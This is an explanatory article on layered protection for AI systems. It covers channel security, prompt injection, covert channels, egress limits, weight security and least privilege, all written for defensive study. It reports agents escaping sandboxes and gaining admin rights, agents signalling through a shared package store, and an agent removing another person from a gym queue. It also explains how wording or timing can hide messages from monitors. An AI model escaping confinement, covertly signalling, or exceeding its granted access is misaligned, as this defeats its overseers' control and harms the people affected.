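# Socio-technical safety for advanced AI: secure communication channels, system architecture and institutional controls as layers of protection

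## What it means to protect an AI system in layers

Layered protection means guarding against a harm with several safeguards, so that one failure is not enough to cause it. Engineers call this defence in depth, and they call each safeguard, or group of safeguards, a layer. Nuclear engineers worked this way for decades before anyone applied the idea to artificial intelligence. It suits advanced AI because developers know many ways to make a system safer, but none of them works every time. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that developers were adopting defence in depth to limit the impact of individual safeguard failures, combining measures from training, deployment and monitoring after release.

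### Safety belongs to the whole system

Those safeguards include people, rules and organisations as well as software. Safety engineers therefore treat the technology and the people, rules and organisations that run it as a single socio-technical system, whose safety depends on all of them. For an AI product, this system includes the trained model, the software around it, the operators and users, and the aims of the company that sells it. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a policy brief from Delft University of Technology, Dobbe (2025) argues that safety makes sense only at the level of this whole system and that AI researchers have mistaken it for the reliability of models.

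Aviation regulators already work on that principle. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings. The accident record supports this practice. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. Software-related crashes came from requirements that missed a hazard, and from wider organisational failures. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, nobody had dealt with the hazard that a fault in one sensor posed to an automatic control system. More testing of the code against its requirements would not have caught this hazard.

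A language model may refuse every dangerous request in a test and still do damage once a company connects it to the payroll system, gives it an administrator's password and assigns nobody to read the logs.

This is difficult for the makers of general-purpose models, who often do not know where their product will be used. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, which is a stronger claim than the argument needs. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the general quality of software with the quality of the metal in an aircraft part. Engineers insist on good metal, though it does not settle whether the aircraft is safe. Similarly, careful training of a model is worth insisting on, but it does not settle whether the system that uses the model is safe.

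They also explain that when engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, the design around it has to compensate with layers of protection, such as a "guard", a separate and well-understood mechanism that checks behaviour while the system runs. In late 2024 they found no mention of such measures in the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they examined, which relied on tests and on adjustments to the model itself. They compared this approach to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

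### From trenches to reactors to computers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, traces the idea to the French and German armies of the First World War, which built deep systems of trenches and strong points to stop an enemy from breaking through the front line. During the Second World War, the engineers of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, feared an explosive release of radiation and set up their own "lines of defense," including trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. The final one was a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear work in 1958, also at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter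 to Congress.

Reactor engineers made the idea of layered protection more precise. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) uses pumps to explain redundancy, independence and diversity. A plant has redundancy if it has several pumps where one would do. If each pump has its own piping and compartment, the plant also has independence, so a flood in one room leaves the other pumps running. If some pumps run on motors and others on steam, it has diversity, which helps when every pump of one type shares a flaw. The plant's layers of protection start with flood-tight doors and earthquake-resistant buildings, continue with emergency cooling and a leak-tight containment structure, and end with emergency plans for the public. Each later layer is there in case the earlier ones fail.

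The number of layers can overstate how well a system is protected. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1961 accident in which a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion. When one event or weakness disables several layers at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

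The phrase "defence in depth" has also never had one fixed meaning, even inside the NRC. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) reviewed the agency's documents back to the 1950s in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* and found that authors had defined the term differently to suit each document. A developer that claims to practise defence in depth has therefore said little until it names the layers and the failures each one covers.

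Computer security also took up the term, and the US Department of Defense and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute have promoted it since the 2000s. Practitioners never agreed on one list of layers. Some sort them into people, process and technology, others by the barriers an intruder has to cross between the network's edge and the data. Ee and colleagues regard this variety as a reasonable response to changing systems and threats, and they think cybersecurity is a better model for AI than nuclear power. Reactors come in a few well-studied designs, engineers can estimate how often their parts fail, and operators can return a plant to a safe state by shutting it down. AI systems are far more varied. Backups also help less in software, because a second copy of a program contains the same bug as the first, whereas a spare pump may keep working after the first wears out.

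By 2026 it was standard in AI safety to describe protection in layers. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarised that year's edition of the international report and quoted its explanation of defence in depth, that if one safeguard fails, "other safeguards may still prevent harm". The word "may" is warranted because, according to the same summary, the report also finds that current measures do not reliably prevent harm and that evidence of how they perform in real use is still limited.

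### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered protection is the Swiss cheese model. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), the psychologist James Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall first sketched it on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987. Wreathall drew overlapping planes for the parts of an organisation, and Reason added the holes. A colleague, Rob Lee, later suggested showing the planes as slices of Swiss cheese.

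*Human error* (Reason, 2000) presented that version to doctors. Each defensive layer is a slice with holes that keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

Reason gives two causes for the holes. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the system, such as the operators at Chernobyl who switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures leave in the system, where they can lie dormant for years. In an AI company, an engineer who pastes a password into a model's instructions commits an active failure, while a monitoring team too small to read its alerts is a latent condition. Reason advises organisations to look for latent conditions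 because they can find and repair them before an accident, whereas specific slips are hard to foresee.

Adding layers also makes a system more complex, and Larouzee and Le Coze list among Reason's early hypotheses the idea that a more complex system can contain more latent weaknesses. Reason still thought a complex, well-defended system was less vulnerable than a simple one with poor defences. Aircraft designers routinely face this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby note that when designers add a fire-suppression system to protect the electronics, they must then analyse what happens if that system fails.

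Critics have called the model simplistic and too general, while Larouzee and Le Coze defend it as a useful picture of how whole organisations fail. A more specific limit for AI is that a layer that rarely fails by accident may fail often against an attacker. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes holes that open and close at random, and a model that draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". Unlike an illness in a hospital, an attacker searches for gaps and can try again after each failed attempt. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports tests in which an adversary with repeated tries could break through about half of the protections.

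### Kinds of layer, and what a layer is for

The layers that protect an AI system fall into three kinds, and a bank branch has all of them.

Channel security covers the paths, or channels, by which information can pass into, out of or between AI systems. The bank's equivalent is the narrow tray under the teller's window, which lets through banknotes and slips but little else. Architecture means the design choices that limit what a system can do, even when part of it misbehaves. The teller's drawer holds a small sum and the vault has a time lock, so neither a robber nor a dishonest teller can take much. An institutional control is a rule, role or outside body that gives named people the information and authority to restrict an AI system or its developer. The bank has an auditor who can read the books and close the branch, and who would be a weak layer with only one of those powers.

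The channel, architecture and institutional layers overlap. For example, a cap on how much data may leave a computer is both a channel control and a design choice. Which layer a safeguard belongs to matters less than whether any layer has no safeguards at all.

A layer's function can also be to prevent a harmful event, detect one, or limit the damage. Reactor engineers have mostly written about prevention and mitigation, while nuclear security, as Drouin and colleagues describe it, relies on "prevention, detection, and response". Builders most easily overrate detection, because an alarm protects nobody until a person or an automatic mechanism acts on it. The table gives one simple AI example for each combination.

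| Kind of layer | Prevent | Detect | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel security | Allow connections only to approved addresses | Inspect outgoing traffic | Cap the amount of data that may leave each day |
| Architecture | Give each component only the access its task needs | Run a separate program that checks each action | Keep systems apart, so that trouble in one stays there |
| Institutional control | Require a named person's approval before release | Give outside inspectors access to records | Give someone the authority to shut the system down |

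### Where the threat comes from

Outside attackers are the most familiar threat, and they range from members of the public to states. Ee and colleagues recall that in 2016, Twitter users took less than a day to make Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, produce highly offensive messages. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders linked to Russia hid code in a software supplier's updates and infected 18,000 companies. Standard defences did not stop the code because it came through the supplier's normal update process.

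Insiders are employees, contractors and anyone else with legitimate access. They are already past the outer layers and often know how the inner ones work. Bloomfield and Rushby count both hostile behaviour and ordinary human error among the ways people can endanger a system they belong to.

The AI system itself can also be the source of harm, which makes AI different from reactors and banks. Ee and colleagues list "sophisticated goal-directed AI systems" as threat actors, alongside states and non-state groups. The concern is greatest for agents, which are AI models run in a loop with tools so they can act over many steps. An agent might pursue its assigned task by a route nobody wanted, or training might have left it with aims its developer did not intend. Either way, it already works inside most of the layers, and the developer may be using a copy of the same model to watch it.

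Groups of agents pose problems that a single agent does not. If they all run on the same model, a text that misleads one will probably mislead the others. They can also pass information to each other and split a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless to a monitor following only one agent. A safety test of a single agent does not cover this last risk.

These sources can also combine. An outsider can bribe an employee, or plant instructions in a web page that an agent will read. Background checks on staff do nothing to stop the planted instructions, and isolating the agent does little to stop an engineer who maintains the isolation.

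### Two published schemes for arranging layers

*Layered Control Architectures for AI Safety* (Choi, Hong and Park, 2026) sorts controls by who exercises them and how quickly they respond. The article, published in the journal *Systems*, compares the views of ten influential thinkers on AI and draws a layered design from them. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the article, names five layers: technical, system, institutional, societal and global. Technical controls respond automatically and in real time to faults in components. System controls address failures that arise in deployment and spread between parts. Institutional controls work more slowly, through formal accountability, and societal controls more slowly still, through public trust and changing norms. Global controls address misuse across borders and rules that differ between countries. In the summary's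 example, an AI system that balances load on an electricity grid needs accurate outputs, human oversight of grid operations, and clear responsibilities with audit trails. It also needs public trust and international energy standards, which come from outside the operator.

The scheme is useful mainly for its breadth, since a company that looks only at its own software would miss the last three layers.

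Ee and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose three ways of checking for gaps in protection instead of one stack of layers. The functional approach starts from the activities an organisation must carry out, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework groups under govern, map, measure and manage. A developer picks the most important activities and puts several independent measures behind each. To foresee misuse, for example, separate teams might do the same analysis without consulting each other. The lifecycle approach follows a model from design to operation and encourages developers to deal with problems early. The threat-based approach catalogues the techniques people use to attack a model or to attack others with one.

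Each approach has a weakness that another partly covers. A list of functions gives little help in setting priorities or checking that every threat is covered. A lifecycle can omit matters that belong to no single stage, such as the security of staff. A catalogue of attacks deals only with adversaries and offers less protection against methods not yet seen. Ee and colleagues recommend starting with functions, for which the most guidance exists. They compared the functional and lifecycle approaches with the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023, and found gaps in risk-management culture, pre-deployment reviews, and post-deployment monitoring and incident response.

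Both schemes are conceptual. Choi and colleagues call theirs "conceptual and theory-building" and leave empirical refinement to future work. Ee and colleagues' comparison can expose a missing safeguard, but it cannot show whether an existing one works. Neither scheme measures how often a layer fails, whether two layers tend to fail together, or how much the two together reduce the likelihood of a harm. Builders can therefore use the schemes as checklists, but not to estimate risk.

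### An imagined laboratory

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 agents that write software. Each agent works in its own sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. The isolation cannot be complete, because each agent must install software packages (ready-made code published by outside programmers), so every sandbox has at least one opening that lets in outside code.

All the agents run on the same model. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, fill one terabyte. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where none of the laboratory's layers of protection exist.

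An outsider could publish a package with hidden instructions and wait for any of the 1,000 agents to install it. An employee who maintains the sandboxes could widen an opening in them, on purpose or by mistake. If the agents gained access to the weights and split them evenly, each would have to send out only one gigabyte.

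## Securing the channels an AI system can use

The laboratory with 1,000 coding agents knows of one opening in every sandbox, for software packages, but there are almost certainly others. Information can also travel through user requests, the notes agents keep between sessions, the tools they call and the machines they share.

A builder first lists every channel the AI system can use and closes those the task does not need. For each channel that stays open, the builder authenticates whoever is at the other end, limits what and how much may pass, and keeps a log. A channel missing from the list gets none of these protections. The cryptographer Matthew Green reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that OpenAI paused training runs of an internal model after an agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup service, to reach a remote chatbot. DNS is easy to overlook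 as a way out because nearly every networked computer uses it.

### Listing the channels and closing some of them

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model with memory, tools and an external environment. The laboratory can start its inventory from those parts, but it also has to add the services its agents share and the store of model weights, since neither belongs to any one agent. Its list might look like this:

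| Channel | What may pass | What the laboratory can close | How it controls the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Requests in, answers out | Anonymous access | Require a login and log each request |
| Tools | Commands out, results in | Tools the task does not use | Approve each tool and version; allow reading without writing where that is enough |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | Memory that outlasts the task | Record the source of each note and delete old ones |
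| Other agents | Requests, results, advice | Messages between agents on unrelated tasks | Send messages through a service that checks the sender and keeps a copy |
| Internet | Web pages, packages, address lookups | Direct connections | Allow approved addresses only and cap the volume |
| Shared services | Files, caches, signs of how busy a machine is | Sharing between unrelated tasks | Give each agent its own copy and a quota |
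| Store of weights | The model itself | All access from the sandboxes | Require two people's approval and cap outgoing data |

Closing a channel usually makes an agent less useful. Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven features, including the outside data they read, the tools they can call and how long their memory lasts, and argue that greater flexibility generally gives attackers more ways in. A builder can ask, for each feature, how little flexibility is enough. For example, an agent that repairs one customer's program doesn't need to remember the previous customer's program.

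The laboratory has to keep a channel open for software packages, but it can still block direct connections to the internet and run an internal server with copies of approved packages. Each sandbox checks that it is connected to the right server and compares every package with a signed list of versions that staff have reviewed. Agents may download but not upload, each has a daily quota, and the server logs every request. Some risk remains, because a reviewer can miss hidden code and an agent can use its choice of packages to signal to anyone who reads the server's log.

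A server that restricts an AI system's network access is also software and can have flaws. According to Green, OpenAI's agents were allowed to reach the network only through a package server in spring 2026, and they got out by chaining several previously unknown flaws in it.

### Confidentiality, integrity and authentication

A channel is confidential if outsiders cannot read the messages sent over it, and it has integrity if nobody can alter them unnoticed. Authentication lets one side check who the other is. The encryption that protects web pages provides confidentiality and integrity, and lets a browser authenticate a website. Agents need authentication in both directions, so that the owner of a tool also knows which agent is calling it.

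Encryption keeps a message confidential only until the recipient decrypts it. Green (2026) illustrates this in *The future of Siri* with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes personal data on locked-down servers and is meant to hide the data even from Apple. An assistant that only summarises messages on those servers can keep them private, but one that books a dinner for six has to search for restaurants and write to the guests. Even if the encryption works perfectly, the assistant's messages may disclose what it has read about the guests, such as that one has an allergy or is having an affair.

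Integrity matters as much for stored data as for messages, because an agent acts on its memory and investigators rely on its logs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes tamper-evident logs, which show whether someone has edited them, among its safeguards. A builder should also deny the agent permission to edit the record of its own actions, which takes less effort but is easy to forget.

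Authentication is harder for agents than for people because an agent acts on somebody else's behalf. The owner of a tool needs to know which program is calling, which user it is working for, and whether that user authorised this particular action. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an attacker gets it to misuse authority that someone else gave it. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes an account of a compromised coding assistant, Cline, passing a developer's authority to a second agent that the developer had never evaluated or approved. *Sub-agent delegation chaining*, a proposal for AI laboratories, would require cryptographic proof that each sub-agent's work traces back to a human instruction. This could expose a sub-agent that no person had ordered, but it would not help if the original instruction was bad.

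An attacker seldom needs to break the encryption on an agent's messages if a program at one end of the connection will do what the attacker wants. Security engineers learned the limits of encryption long before they had agents to protect. *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (Schneier, 2026) revisits a 2010 column in which Schneier called cryptography "singularly ill-suited" to the main network security problems of the day, including worms, identity theft and break-ins.

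### What agent protocols secure

Developers increasingly connect agents through two open protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, standardises how agents call tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in 2025, standardises how agents from different organisations describe themselves and hand each other tasks. Both rely on ordinary web security, so internet connections can be encrypted and the operator of a tool or agent can demand credentials from callers. An MCP tool that runs on the user's own computer has no network connection to encrypt, and it usually has all the permissions of the account that started it.

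Neither protocol checks that a tool behaves as described, or that a request from a properly identified agent is sensible. Tool descriptions can themselves carry an attack, because a model reads them to decide how to use its tools. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that the operator of a malicious MCP server can hide instructions in them to extract private data. Such a server looks the same to the agent as a legitimate one.

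Record-keeping is also left to the builder. When one online service asks for access to another, the user normally sees a consent screen, and security staff can later inspect and revoke the permission. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents Are Talking Are You Listening* contrasts this with calls between agents, where trust lasts only as long as the call and there is no consent screen or log of what the agents shared. This description is too sweeping for MCP, whose optional authorisation rules build on the standard behind those consent screens, but it is fair when a company connects agents and adds no safeguards.

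### Prompt injection

A digital signature on a message proves who sent it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that an agent can safely act on it. For example, a supplier's infected computer can sign an invoice that contains a thief's bank details, and the signature will pass every check.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text that a model is supposed to read as information works on it as a command. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it retrieves as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably treat the documents purely as data. An attacker can put malicious instructions in the user's input (direct prompt injection) or in a web page, email or document that an agent later reads (indirect prompt injection).

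Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025 and has since been patched by Microsoft. A specially written email could make Copilot expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Encrypting the email in transit would not have prevented this, because Copilot was supposed to read it.

Injected text can also remain in an agent's memory long before it has any effect. Chu describes an attack called MINJA, which plants false memories through ordinary queries, without direct access to the memory store. It succeeded in planting them 98.2% of the time, though an agent may never act on them. If it does, it may do so weeks later in an unrelated session, and that session's log will show no unusual input.

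An AI agent should treat messages from other agents with the same suspicion as web pages. Green reports that OpenAI found its agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents". He points out that an agent that obeys planted text and also forwards it has both ingredients of a computer worm. Authentication would help an agent reject messages from unknown senders, but it does little against a known agent that has already taken in the malicious text.

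Filters catch some of these attacks, but Kim and colleagues also list harmful inputs that contain no instructions, such as a malicious software package or a false value in a payment. A filter that looks for commands will miss both. It is more dependable to assume that some malicious text will get through and to restrict what the agent can do after reading it. For example, an agent that has just opened an unknown web page might lose its permission to send email. Information-flow control, which is part of the system's design, applies such rules systematically by tracking where data came from.

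### Lampson's confinement problem

The channels discussed so far are ones the builder knows about and can control. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) asked whether anyone could run an untrusted program on private data and be sure that it passed none of the data to the program's owner. He called this the confinement problem. Lampson noted that the customer has wrong answers as evidence if such a program does its job badly, but a leak of the customer's data generally leaves no sign.

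His first examples of leaks are obvious. The program can store the data until its owner calls it, write them to a file, or send them in a message. It can also encode them in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. The cleverest example uses only the rule that a file open for writing cannot be open for reading at the same time. The program opens a file to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero, and its owner reads the signal by trying to open the same file. With two more files to mark when each bit is ready and when it has arrived, the program can send a stream of any length without writing anything into the files.

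In the last example, the program alternates between heavy and light work, and the owner runs another program on the same machine and notices how fast the machine responds. Lampson called this kind of path a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information. The term now covers any path that carries information although nobody designed or permitted it to.

Lampson then looked for rules that would stop the leaks. Total isolation, which bars the program from calling any other program, would be enough but "quite impractical", since even reading a file involves the operating system. A workable rule is that anything the confined program calls must either be trustworthy or be confined too. For the remaining channels, the customer has to dictate what the program puts into them. For example, the customer can work out the bill in advance, and the operating system can slow the program down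 so that its load on the machine follows a fixed pattern. Lampson thought this possible in principle but inefficient in practice. For customers who can tolerate a small leak, he suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a more efficient alternative.

The laboratory's agents have modern versions of most of these paths. A usage bill lists how much text an agent processed, response times vary with its workload, and a shared store of downloaded packages works like the file in the example. OpenAI's agents used one such store as a message board, although each worked in a separate sandbox.

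### Why a covert channel rarely closes completely

Any resource that two programs share can carry a message if one program can change it and the other can detect the change. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that such channels usually arise from software that is working as intended, so fixing bugs does not remove them. Security controls can also create them. Millen (1987) gives the example of error messages that deny access to an object. If an agent can influence whether another agent's request succeeds, each outcome can stand for a one or a zero.

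Adding noise slows the leak without stopping it. Claude Shannon's information theory gives the rate. If the receiver misreads each bit with probability *p*, every attempt conveys on average

C = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

C is zero when *p* is 0.5, because the receiver is only guessing. When *p* is 0.4, the receiver does barely better than guessing and C is about 0.03, but a sender making ten attempts a second can still transmit about 0.3 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 15 minutes.

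The US government developed a practical routine for dealing with covert channels. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, Gligor (1993) explains how to estimate a channel's speed from the total time needed to set the signal, read it, and switch between the sending and receiving programs and back. For one channel in an operating system called Secure Xenix, these steps took about 3, 12 and 6 milliseconds, which allows about 47 bits a second. The engineer can then eliminate the channel, slow it down, or monitor its use.

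Each way of limiting these channels has drawbacks. Giving every program a fixed share of memory eliminates some channels, but leaves memory idle when a program does not need its share. Blurring the clock that programs can see, to stop them timing each other accurately, reduced one system's performance by 5–6%. Dummy programs that interfere with the signal can remove up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity, but also slow everyone else's work. Monitoring has less overhead, but a sender can encrypt the data first, so an auditor who spots the leak still cannot tell what leaked.

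*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Department of Defense's criteria for trusted computers, classed covert channels faster than 100 bits a second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It accepted channels slower than 1 bit a second in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to monitor any faster than one bit every ten seconds. Gligor objected that a fixed threshold ignores what information the computer holds. His objection is even stronger for a laboratory whose secrets range in size from a few bytes to terabytes.

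Language models also add a channel that the engineers of the 1970s did not face. The choice between different wordings of the same thought can carry a message. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *The Challenge of Monitoring Covert Interactions and Behavioral Shifts in LLM Agents*, explains that two texts can look identical to a human reader and still differ in the units a model processes. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, observes that neither approving the recipient nor scanning for forbidden content addresses the possibility that a harmless-looking message is itself a covert channel.

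A stricter output format leaves less room for hidden information. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could carry only a few bits or tens of bits. Similarly, an agent that must answer with one of 16 fixed codes can convey at most four bits per answer, apart from what it conveys by timing. Such a format may suit an agent that sorts support tickets, but not one that writes software, whose output has to be long and varied.

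### The arithmetic of outgoing data

Egress controls limit where data can go when it leaves a system and how fast it can leave. A speed limit protects model weights well because they are so large. The laboratory's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Dividing that size by the connection's speed in bits per second gives the number of seconds a thief needs to copy them.

| What a thief copies | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 1 bit a second |
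|---|---|---|---|
| One terabyte of weights | 2.2 hours | 93 days | About 250,000 years |
| A 32-byte key | 0.26 microseconds | 0.26 milliseconds | 4.3 minutes |

Cutting the speed from a gigabit to a megabit per second turns a theft that could take about two hours into one that takes three months. The same cut makes no practical difference for the key, which is only 256 bits long. Even the 1 bit per second that the old guideline accepted is far too fast, because it would leak the whole key in just over four minutes.

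Gligor makes the same comparison with satellite images. A covert channel of 10,000 bits a second would take over an hour to leak 0.2% of a collection of 10,000 pictures, a threat he considered negligible. A channel 100,000 times slower could leak a 64-bit key in under 11 minutes, when the key was supposed to stay secret for eight hours. Small secrets therefore need a different defence. The laboratory should keep keys where the agents cannot read them, have a separate program use the keys on the agents' behalf, and replace keys often enough that a stolen one soon becomes useless.

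A cap also has to apply to the combined traffic of all agents. If the laboratory allows each of its 1,000 agents one megabit a second, together they can send a gigabit a second, enough to send out the weights in 2.2 hours instead of 93 days. A thief may also settle for a compressed copy that works slightly worse. A copy a quarter of the size would take 23 days to send under a total cap of one megabit a second.

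The cap must be high enough to allow legitimate traffic. Suppose the laboratory also sells access to its model and sends customers a million tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at about four bytes each. That takes 32 megabits a second, enough to carry the weights out in under three days. The computers that hold the weights should therefore have their own connection with a lower limit, and the path to customers should carry only text. Slowing the theft to 93 days helps only if somebody is monitoring the traffic, because a team that reviews it once a quarter could miss the whole theft.

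Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the computers that hold model weights, among more than 100 security measures. Others include requiring two people to approve any access to the weights and allowing only listed programs to run on staff computers. The company's systems can also block unusual outgoing traffic when it is detected. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limit so low that a thief who had compromised much of the rest of the system would still struggle to copy out the weights before someone noticed. It did not announce a figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot do the table's calculation for Claude.

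To set the egress limits, Anthropic had to inventory the ways data left its internal systems, which is the first step in securing channels. The company credits this work with also improving its ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

### How strong an attacker the weights can withstand

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, introduced the scale usually used to rate the security of model weights. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer could probably stop.

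| Level | Attackers a developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations in their top-priority operations |

RAND's security levels apply to whole organisations, so a developer cannot reach one through encryption or a cap on outgoing data alone. A developer whose network could withstand a foreign intelligence service remains at a low level if one bribed engineer can steal a copy of the model weights. RAND expected SL5, the highest level, to take years of work and require help from governments.

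Anthropic uses its own scale, but its descriptions can be roughly matched to the SL levels. Its earlier standard covered opportunistic theft, which corresponds to SL2. The standard it adopted in 2025 is meant to defend against "sophisticated non-state attackers", which is close to SL3, although the company said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The 2025 standard was not meant to defend against states, the attackers that define SL4 and SL5.

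The events of 2026 are better evidence of OpenAI's security than any stated target. According to Green, by July 19 agents inside the company had administrator rights on a research cluster and were reading cloud secrets. He argues that the main security team looked after products, while nobody had clear authority to secure training and evaluation runs. Administrator rights on one cluster do not amount to stolen weights, but a company that failed to stop its own software from getting that far would have trouble arguing that its research systems were at SL3, which covers insider threats.

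### Encryption against oversight

Encryption that keeps outsiders from reading the agents' messages also blocks the laboratory's own monitors if they only watch the network. The usual solution is to route traffic through a gateway that decrypts each message, records it and encrypts it again. Overseers can then read everything, but so can anyone who breaks into the gateway. The law firm ZwillGen makes the same objection to laws that would require messaging companies to store their users' keys, saying the store would become "a treasure trove of a target", especially for foreign state hackers.

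A less familiar version of the conflict concerns the working notes that many models write before they answer. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not show customers these notes in full. Green explains in a May 2026 post on encrypted reasoning that the provider's server may not keep a conversation in memory between requests, so it sends the customer's software an encrypted copy of the notes, which the software returns with the next request. A company that runs an agent this way stores a record of the agent's reasoning that only the provider can read, so the company's overseers must rely on summaries and the agent's actions.

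The encryption kept customers' overseers from reading the model's hidden reasoning, but it did not reliably stop attackers. Green found that he could take an encrypted block from one customer's account and have the model accept it in another's, which suggested that each provider used a single key for all its customers. In one test, a social security number from the first session appeared in the second. Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that by August 2026 a group of researchers had gone further and recovered hidden reasoning in readable form.

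Even unbroken encryption would have left a covert channel. Green gave a model a secret with instructions never to reveal it, then asked it to think briefly if a chosen bit of the secret was 0 and at length if it was 1. The visible answer was the same either way. In 80 trials on an eight-bit secret, both the length of the encrypted notes and the model's response time indicated the bits. This is the same kind of leak as in Lampson's last example, with a language model in place of the busy program. Green doubts that better encryption can fix it, because the leak comes from the model reasoning about the secret at all.

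Police and intelligence agencies have argued with technology companies about access to encrypted data for more than a decade. In *Everything is about to "go dark"*, an August 2026 post, Green recalls that the dispute cooled after 2016, when the FBI found that it could pay an outside company to break into a locked iPhone. He now expects AI systems to find and help repair so many software flaws that, within about two years, major programs will have none left that let agencies break in remotely. Governments would then press companies to build backdoors, which he worries foreign attackers would also use.

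That argument is about people's phones and only partly applies to AI. A laboratory owns its agents and owes them no privacy from itself, so it can record their messages before encryption without weakening the encryption. It still has to guard the record as carefully as the messages, since a log of messages from 1,000 coding agents will contain passwords and unreleased code.

A company that hosts agents for other businesses has to keep its customers' data private, but an investigator may need that data after an accident to find out what an agent did. One compromise is to keep an open log of which agent called which tool and when, but encrypt the contents of the calls with a key that takes two people to use. Overseers could then spot an odd pattern of calls immediately, but they would need the key to read what the agent said. Even with the key, they might miss a message hidden in the wording.

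## Choosing an architecture that limits what a failure can do

Sooner or later one of the laboratory's 1,000 agents will install a malicious package or follow an instruction planted in a web page. The harm this causes depends on the architecture, which a builder can choose at two levels. The system around the model determines which files, keys and machines an agent can reach. The design of the model determines whether it acts at all, and whether anyone can read its reasoning. Most builders buy their model from someone else, so they control only the system around it.

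### Access, credentials and isolation

Least privilege is the rule that each component gets only the access its task needs. An agent that repairs one program needs to change that program's files, read its documentation and run its tests. It does not need access to the payroll database or the other 999 agents' projects. Builders know the rule but often break it because broad permissions save them from working out in advance what an agent will need.

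In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) retell a case that ABC News reported in Australia. A man asked his agent if it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The man told it to undo this at once, but it could not. The gym's software should have refused the request. The agent also had more access than the job required, since it could call commands that were not available on the gym's ordinary booking page.

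Giving each agent its own credentials applies the rule to a group of agents. Suppose that 1,000 agents each work on a separate project, and that each has a 0.1% chance per day of coming under an attacker's control, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker controls at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If all the agents share one password that opens every project, the attacker then gets all 1,000 projects, so the expected loss is about 632 projects a day. If each agent's password opens only its own project, the expected loss is one project a day. Staff can also cancel one agent's access without stopping the rest, and can see in the log which agent did what. Separate credentials help much less against a malicious package that every agent installs, because the attacker can then collect all the passwords at once.

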